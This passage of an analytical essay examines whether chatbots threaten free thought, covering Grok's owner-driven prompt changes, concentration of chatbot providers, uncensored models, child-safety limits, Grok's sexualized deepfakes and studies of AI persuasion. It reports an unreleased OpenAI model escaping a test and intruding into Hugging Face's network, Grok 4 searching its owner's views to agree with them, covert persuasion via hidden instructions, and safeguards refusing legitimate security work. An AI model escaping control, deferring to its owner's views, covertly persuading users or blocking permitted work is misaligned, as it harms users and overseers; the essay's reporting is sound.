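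The original audits used models that are now old, and Messing, another of the researchers, repeated the main ones on current models. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the new models had memorised far more state-media phrases than the old ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages, and it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English.

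This route gives a government much less control than a direct order. The government cannot choose the answer to a particular question or change it quickly, and a developer that notices the problem can filter the text or correct the model during tuning. But the same text can influence chatbots from several competing companies at once, which no single owner can do.

### What Elon Musk changed in Grok

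The best-documented attempts by an owner to change a chatbot's politics are Elon Musk's at xAI. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his main concerns (WBUR, 2025).

Several other changes to Grok became public in 2025.

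| Date | What Grok did or was told | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| February | A new instruction stopped it naming Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation | Users of X discovered the instruction |
| May | It raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects | Users saw the replies |
| Early July | New instructions told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to make "politically incorrect" claims | Users complained of a tilt to the right, and xAI was by then publishing its prompts |
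| 8 July | It posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler | The posts were public |
| Mid-July | Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering political questions | Its displayed reasoning mentioned the searches |

xAI did not accept that its owner was behind the first two changes. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the company attributed the February instruction to an employee who had not obtained approval. The company also said that the change in May broke its internal policies. *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* notes that xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after that episode. If the company's account is accurate, one member of staff could change what Grok told everyone who used it, which is as worrying as an owner's order.

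The changes in early July were deliberate. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, Grok's instructions called for politically incorrect answers. When the New York Times tested it again, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016.

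Two days later, Grok was posting extremist material. In a statement reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed old code in an update that was live for 16 hours and made Grok copy the views in the posts it was replying to. The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior* adds that the faulty instructions included one not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI corrected the extremism by removing these instructions but kept its political aim, still telling Grok to assume bias in the media and to avoid simply echoing consensus views.

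These episodes show that an owner can act quickly but that a system prompt gives only imprecise control. The New York Times gave an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the answers on social issues were probably the ones he most wanted to change.

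A prompt such as "be politically incorrect" leaves the model to work out its answers from what it learned in training, and much of what people call politically incorrect online is racist. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that changing a single sentence can fundamentally alter how these systems respond. This also makes the result hard to predict. An owner who wants finer control has to retrain the model, which takes longer. Grok 3 agreed with strongly liberal users about abortion and Grok 4.3 no longer did, so xAI may since have retrained the model in this way.

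Publishing the prompts helps outsiders but does not show them everything. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* points out that nothing in Grok 4's official prompt told it to consult Musk. On contentious subjects, the prompt called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that the model identified itself as xAI's product and searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to agree with them. The company then added an instruction to base responses on independent analysis. People who had read only the published prompt would not have expected the behaviour. Outsiders found it because Grok displayed its reasoning, which a company can easily hide.

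### How concentrated the power is

Musk's changes affected a fairly small chatbot. Based on Pew's February 2026 survey, a change to ChatGPT would affect about nine in ten American chatbot users, and a change to Grok about one in six. These are shares of people, not conversations, so they are not market shares in the usual sense. They show that two companies, OpenAI and Google, reach most Americans who use chatbots.

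The same survey shows that many people already use more than one chatbot. Since 44 per cent of adults used ChatGPT and 24 per cent used Gemini, but only 49 per cent used any chatbot, at least 19 per cent must have used both (44 + 24 − 49). That is nearly two in five chatbot users, who could notice if the two gave very different accounts of the same event, but only if they asked both the same question. Someone who uses Gemini for homework and ChatGPT for politics would not see the difference.

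Counting chatbots also understates the power of the companies that make the models. The Oversight Board stresses that the same model can run a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service and an independent developer's writing app. Businesses that build such products can add their own instructions, but they may struggle to override a restriction trained into the model by the company that made it. Their customers may not know whose model they are using.

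Concentration matters less if the leading models disagree, because dissatisfied users can then switch. The models disagree a great deal on some questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed widely in The Washington Post's test, as did Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast in the Oversight Board's, which could not happen if all the models followed a single official line.

On other questions they are much more alike. Most leaned left in the questionnaires and the partisan ratings, and all the current models Messing tested described China more favourably in Chinese. These similarities probably come from what the companies have in common, such as text from the same websites and tuning data copied from one another's models. A user can avoid one company's decisions by switching to a competitor, but this doesn't help with a slant that all the companies' models share.

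Owners also fail to get the politics they want. Gab's supposedly conservative model leaned left in the Post's test, and so did Grok, nearly a year after Musk's changes. If owners cannot reliably move their own chatbots to the right, it is an exaggeration to say that one person can dictate what millions believe. But most of these failures involve a chatbot's general outlook. Suppressing a single fact is easier, as the February instruction about Musk and Trump showed.

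The third premise is therefore true of China, where one state sets the tests that every public chatbot must pass. It is only partly true elsewhere, because the few companies that supply most of the answers compete, and their models often differ. Some of the changes these companies make are easier to notice than others. Users quickly noticed when Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. But a newspaper had to test Grok repeatedly to measure a shift across many subjects, even though Musk had announced his intentions. An owner who said nothing and changed the answers about a single tax bill slightly each month would probably escape notice.

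## Demand for uncensored models and the case for limits

A user who distrusts ChatGPT's owner can try a rival chatbot, and some companies advertise theirs as unrestricted or conservative. Hobbyists also publish altered versions of open-weight models that refuse few requests or none. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). People who ask for an uncensored model want quite different things, so whether any of these alternatives would help depends on what the user dislikes about ChatGPT.

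### What people mean by "uncensored"

| What the user wants | What would provide it | Is an uncensored model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless refusals | More accurate safety tuning and filters | No |
| Adult content | A mode for adults, with some check on age | Only if mainstream companies won't offer one |
| A chatbot that shares their politics | Different tuning or a different system prompt | No, and it may not help |
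| Privacy | Any open-weight model on the user's own machine | No |
| No limits at all | A model that refuses nothing | Yes |

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. The rest included programs for erotic role-play, stories and coding. The researchers judged 25 per cent of the programs explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and thought the others could be used for good or bad ends. An abandoned experiment counts the same as a popular app in these figures, so they are a poor guide to how many people want each kind of program.

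Adult content is the clearest case of a company withholding something lawful that adults want. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes an October 2025 post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health. He conceded that this made it less useful to many people without such problems, and promised erotica for verified adults that December. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that it still had no launch date in September. Adults may reasonably resent the restriction, but it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT treats their politics fairly.

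### Arguments for user control

People who run a model on their own computer have a good claim to decide what it writes. The claim is weaker for ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's computers, though users may still own what they want help with. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to look for security flaws in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a single-line fix, and then Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic lets security workers apply for an exemption, but the engineer objected to waiting several days, handing over identity documents and losing any exemption from data retention.

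Anthropic could reply that its model cannot distinguish a website's owner from an attacker, since both can claim to be the owner. Checking identities is a sensible solution, but it requires users to give up some privacy, and privacy is one reason people want control.

Cultures also differ, but a few American companies set rules on nudity, religion and insult for users everywhere. Developers could set different defaults for each country, but a government that dislikes criticism would describe its demands as local custom, and the chatbot could just as easily be adapted to meet them. It would be safer to let users choose their own settings within limits that protect other people.

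Novelists and researchers need material that looks bad out of context, such as a murderer's monologue or a collection of racist slogans. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports complaints that an August update made the Gemini app block harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to another text format. The app's rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. Complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens. Leading models nearly always pass the standard tests of over-refusal, but those tests mostly use the API and would miss a filter that exists only in the app.

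A story can also contain real instructions. If a fictional chemist correctly explains how to make a nerve agent, the reader learns the same thing as from a manual. Developers can let a model write a scene in which the chemist builds the weapon but have it keep the recipe vague.

Many users distrust corporate judgement, and the story of ChatGPT's adult mode gives them some reason to, because investors had a say in what adults could read. But loosening a chatbot's limits is also a corporate judgement, and a company may do it to attract users. Distrust of companies is therefore a better argument for outside scrutiny and real competition than for no limits.

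### When safeguards blocked an investigation

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, found in July 2026 that an AI system had broken into its network. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure, says the intruder left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands and the providers' safeguards blocked them.

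SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) also reports that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The company ran the model on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. It finished the analysis in hours, when such work would normally take days.

Bianco (2026), writing for the security company Cisco Talos, says in *The safety penalty* that the refusals delayed the response but doesn't say by how much. Bianco argues that safeguards slow defenders down while attackers choose models that don't refuse. Hugging Face could switch quickly to a model that doesn't refuse because hosting such models is its business. Most security teams lack the computing power and staff to do that, and would have gone back to reading the log by hand.

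The incident also supports the case for limits, because the damage was done by an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed its guardrails. Hugging Face did not name the models with limits that then refused to help investigate, so it is hard to judge whether their rules were badly drawn. It advises other companies to have a vetted model ready on their own machines before an attack.

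### Arguments for limits

Even very rare malicious users matter when a chatbot has a huge audience. If one user in ten million wanted to poison a city's water, a service with 900 million users would have 90 of them. Refusing to explain how to do it barely inconveniences other users.

The best reply is that those 90 people can use an uncensored model instead. The strength of this reply depends on how capable such models are. If open-weight models match the best closed ones after a few months, and somebody then publishes an uncensored version, a closed model's refusals delay a determined expert by about that long, though they may stop a clumsy attacker altogether. That delay is worth having if it gives governments and companies time to prepare, but it does not justify blocking large amounts of legitimate work.

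The second reason for limits is to protect children. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes how OpenAI began in August 2026 to move every user it identified as under 18 to a stricter version that avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. Defenders of user control can accept this and still object when rules written for children restrict what adults may read.

Separating minors from adults is hard. Suppose that 10 per cent of users are minors, and that the system identifies 90 per cent of them but also mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. Out of 1,000 users, it would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. Those adults could prove their age with a document, but they would give up more privacy. The safeguards in the teenage version also have to work. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT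 for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the promised safeguards did not work.

The third reason for limits is that a chatbot can harm people who never used it. Users can switch chatbots if they dislike the rules, but that option doesn't protect a woman whose photograph somebody else uploads.

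### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests soared after Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

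The New York Times used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of just over 3 million sexualized images. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children and covered two more days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) similarly reports that 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing.

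The campaign group extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children from 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lower number would be appalling.

Some of the images of adults probably showed consenting or fictional people, so the totals overstate the number of victims. But even if only a tenth of the 1.8 million showed a real woman without her consent, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The legal publication Lawfare adds that a woman could receive a notification for each new image, so the harassment reached her directly.

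X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week, X said it would stop Grok's account on X from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

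Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, quotes Virginia's claim that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users, and that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to "assume good intent". No court has ruled on these claims. xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened its protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a separate lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers used one girl's school photographs.

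Weak limits were one cause, but Musk's post also publicised the feature, and X gave every image an audience it would not have had if someone had made it with a model on their laptop. Still, the fall after 8 January shows that even a crude restriction made a large difference.

A libertarian would say that the law should punish the people who made the images rather than restrict the tool. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July xAI itself sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children. Such lawsuits may deter some people, but they begin after the harm, and no court could deal with hundreds of thousands of images a week. A rule against undressing real people would have prevented most of the harm. It might also block a mildly satirical picture of a politician in a swimsuit, but it would not remove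 any political argument from Grok.

### Whether the alternatives deliver

Users who want fewer refusals can clearly switch chatbots, contrary to the fourth premise of the Orwellian charge, that users cannot readily leave. xAI marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and tests of political requests support this claim, but few Americans use it. Perhaps most people rarely get a refusal that bothers them, or they stay with the first chatbot they tried.

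A conservative chatbot is harder to find than an uncensored one. Grok and Gab's Arya both leaned left in The Washington Post's test, and The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers. Removing refusals is apparently much easier than changing a model's general outlook, so a buyer can learn little about the politics of a model's answers from a label such as "uncensored".

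Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some cybersecurity researchers have moved from restricted American models to open-weight ones, sometimes Chinese. They have more reason to switch than most people, because they encounter refusals at work, and more of the skills needed to do it.

### The cost of running a model oneself

A model on the user's own machine offers the most independence, because nobody else can read the conversations or change the answers. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is far too big for this. It has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even heavily compressed, at half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1,500 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 47 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each just to hold it.

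An 8-billion-parameter model in the same format takes about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41 per cent of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs catalogued. Anyone comfortable installing software can run one, but small models contain less factual knowledge than large ones and produce more false statements. A user who leaves ChatGPT because its account of a tax bill seems slanted may get an incorrect account from a small model.

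Renting is the practical compromise because it makes the model affordable. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At that rate, a 500-word answer costs less than one cent, or a few cents if the model reasons at length first. But the company that hosts the model can add its own filters, and it receives the conversation, so users give up much of their privacy.

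Open weights protect users from depending on a single host. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights allows other organisations to host and modify the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

### How far behind open-weight models are

Users also lose little by leaving if the alternative is nearly as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to have reached its score on a combined index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable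 5.2, scored 368.

Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so launch-day figures understate how far behind these models usually are. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without making a model more useful. Counting companies' unreleased models would widen the gap. It has still narrowed over several years. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo,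 which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Even a ten-month lag hardly matters for most political questions. A model from early 2026 can explain the arguments for and against a carbon tax well, and web search can supply recent news. The lag matters more to programmers and scientists, who may put up with refusals to get the most capable model.

A model's country of origin may matter more than the lag. Someone who leaves ChatGPT over political restrictions and picks the strongest open-weight model gets one from a company that works under China's content rules. Making it refuse less would not necessarily stop it from giving the Chinese government's account of Taiwan or Tiananmen. An American open-weight model avoids those rules but lags about three months more.

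The fourth premise is therefore weak for people who choose their own chatbot and mainly want fewer refusals. It is stronger for people who want a chatbot with different politics, since many alternatives share the same political lean. It is strongest for people who never chose their chatbot, such as many employees and readers of AI search summaries.

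## Whether slanted or missing answers change what people believe

People who read AI summaries in search results, or who use the chatbot their employer has licensed, seldom compare answers from different models. If the answers they get are slanted, the harm depends on whether this changes what people believe or say, which is the fifth premise of the Orwellian charge.

A chatbot could change what people believe in four ways. Suppose a user is interested in universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot could openly argue for the policy. It could give an apparently neutral explanation that makes the policy sound appealing. It could leave out a trial that went badly. Or, if the user is writing to a newspaper about the policy, it could suggest how to end each sentence.

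### Open persuasion

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is more than a typical political advertisement does, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the conversations took roughly six minutes and moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris.

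Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 voters in Canada, where the effect was nearly three times as large. Science in Poland, a news service, reports that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from citing facts and data. The models made some false claims, and made more of them when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covers policies rather than candidates. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a model set up to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 6 for a 200-word message from the same model. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. Personalizing the conversation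 by telling the model about the user's views and background added less than half a point, a much smaller effect than many people fear.

Tuning a model affected its persuasiveness more than scaling it up. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were thought to be the same size. That difference was larger than the predicted gain from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power, though OpenAI may not have intended its later training to make the model more persuasive. Training or instructing models specifically to persuade also made their claims less accurate.

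*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a charity test, AI increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

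The models seem to have beaten the debaters because they said more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited one model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader had made things up. Most of the effect wore off, however. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

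*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive, even though Anthropic has tried to train Claude to avoid rhetoric that might unduly change people's political views.

The evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot that flatters its users makes them more certain of their views. Smithsonian Magazine reports that people in Lin's experiment became more attached to their own candidate after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations about subjects such as housing and immigration only lowered people's confidence in their views, even when the researchers had told the model to strengthen those views.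 The loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days.

All these experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has begun. Participants in Lin's experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and continued anyway. Other users might leave or trust the chatbot less. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Mainstream chatbots also seldom campaign. In the Princeton audit of real accounts, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate.

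### Slant that readers do not notice

Ordinary answers can influence people without any attempt to persuade them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read summaries that GPT-4o had written with a liberal slant, with a conservative slant, or without political instructions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

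Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Participants who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, compared with 3.57 for those who read GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 for the deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 for the deliberately conservative ones.

The gap between Wikipedia and the default summaries is 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. In a random pair with one reader from each group, the GPT-4o reader would be more liberal only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. The effect was too small to detect separately among liberals, moderates or conservatives.

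Wikipedia is not perfectly neutral either, so the experiment shows that the two sources have slightly different effects, but not how far each is from neutral. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way. Wikipedia's readers can at least look up who changed an article and why. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, contrasts this openness with the opaque development of chatbots.

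*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a hidden political instruction in everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

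The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect could be zero, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive index based on three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

Many participants never saw the covert arguments. After five weeks, only a third of the treated group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, but 40 per cent of the treated group still never encountered the subject. When the chatbot raised basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose conversations offered more openings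 received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instruction rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it less during the experiment, so a company might not lose customers quickly.

Shu's effect is about four times as large as the covert effect Velez and colleagues found, but the two results are consistent because the experiments measured different things.

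| | Shu and colleagues | Velez and colleagues, covert argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the slanted text | Everyone in the group | About 60 per cent of the group |
| What they saw | Whole summaries of two events | A few sentences, usually in a conversation about something else |
| When they gave their opinion | Straight after reading | Hours to weeks later |
| Average effect | 0.14 standard deviations | 0.034 standard deviations |

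Limited reach and fading could together explain the whole gap. If an effect of 0.14 reached only half the people, the average would fall to 0.07, and if half of that had faded by the final survey, it would be 0.035. The amount of fading is a guess, but the results of the covert experiment suggest that fading mattered. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 among people whom the arguments reached. Among the quarter of participants who had an opportunity for the subject to come up within a day of the final survey, the estimate rises to 0.14, the same as Shu's. They warn against treating this comparison as causal, because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in that quarter.

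Timing also explains part of the difference between 1 point and 21, since people answered the survey immediately after the open conversation. Some of the 21 points would have disappeared within weeks.

Shu's experiment is the better guide to how a slanted answer affects someone who asks a political question, and the covert experiment to how much influence a company could gain by quietly promoting one policy. A model's general lean can affect any political answer, but people seldom ask for one. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting.

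A determined company could influence people more than the researchers did, because they changed only the system prompt and told the chatbot to be discreet, whereas a company could also train its model to persuade. That would make the company easier to catch, since independent auditors who regularly asked the same questions would see the answers change. The experiment also used an issue on which most Americans have no firm opinion, so the same method would probably have even less effect on views about abortion or immigration.

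### Missing information

Most experiments on chatbots test the effect of what a model says, not what it omits. The closest evidence on omission comes from state censorship. Between 2015 and 2017, Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives the sample size as 1,800 students, while *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives it as 1,400.

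Access alone did not lead the students to politically sensitive news, so Chen and Yang encouraged some of them with quizzes for four months. Each quiz paid $2.50 and required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times, according to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship. These students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students with access alone, and 23 per cent of those newly exposed later paid for access themselves.

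This small amount of reading had a surprisingly large effect. Lantern reports that access combined with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across everything the researchers measured. The American Economic Association reports that the students knew more about current events, became more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government, and were more likely to plan on leaving China. They told other students little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens could get round it.

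The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains why censorship can work even when it is incomplete. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, she describes two methods that redirect people without making the censorship obvious. "Friction" makes information slightly harder to reach, and "flooding" buries it under other material. Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* compares friction to a tax on information. Determined readers make the extra effort, but most people have no particular reason to and read something else.

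Friction works less well when people notice it. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) argue in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that when a government suddenly blocks something people already use, some of them learn to evade the block and gain access to much more. In one case, Roberts found that people who had got over the firewall to look at pictures of pop stars soon moved on to banned political sites. Her review *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020) concludes that to resist censorship, people must be aware of it, have a reason to look for the information, and have the means to get it.

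On this account, a partial answer keeps people from a fact more effectively than an open refusal does, because a user who gets a fluent account of basic income that omits the failed trial has no reason to look for the trial. The user could check another chatbot or a search engine within seconds, but Chen and Yang's students could also have looked elsewhere and mostly didn't.

The comparison with China is flawed. The students had grown up with censored newspapers, schools and search engines, so they could learn a great deal from a few minutes of foreign news. An American whose chatbot omits a fact may already have heard it from a relative or on television, in which case hearing it from the chatbot would change little. The experiment also measured the effect of reading foreign newspapers, which have their own slant, so it does not isolate the effect of the missing facts.

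Another difference is that most of the students had not thought to look for sensitive news, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a political question already wants to know something. That makes chatbot users more likely to notice a refusal and look elsewhere. But an omission also affects them when they are most ready to learn, and a chatbot gives them one finished answer where a search engine would list several sources. The Chinese evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that people rarely look for information they don't know is missing, even when it is easy to get. It is a poor guide to how much a chatbot's omissions change beliefs in a country with a free press.

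### What people write

Chatbots now draft much of what people write, so they could change what people say as well as what they believe. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant influenced both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

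Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested the idea again in 2026 with more political topics, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that when a participant typed "In my view", the AI assistant offered to finish the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional.

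People who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. The open debate on basic income in the study by Velez and colleagues moved people about as far, although the issues and questions differed. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's view. A disclaimer about possible mistakes did not protect people.

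Naaman says that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election. That may be right, but a half-point shift on a survey taken straight after writing falls far short of a changed vote. The researchers also deliberately made the assistant argue one side. A commercial assistant that finishes sentences in a mildly left-leaning way would presumably have a weaker effect, just as GPT-4o's default summaries had half the effect of its deliberately liberal ones.

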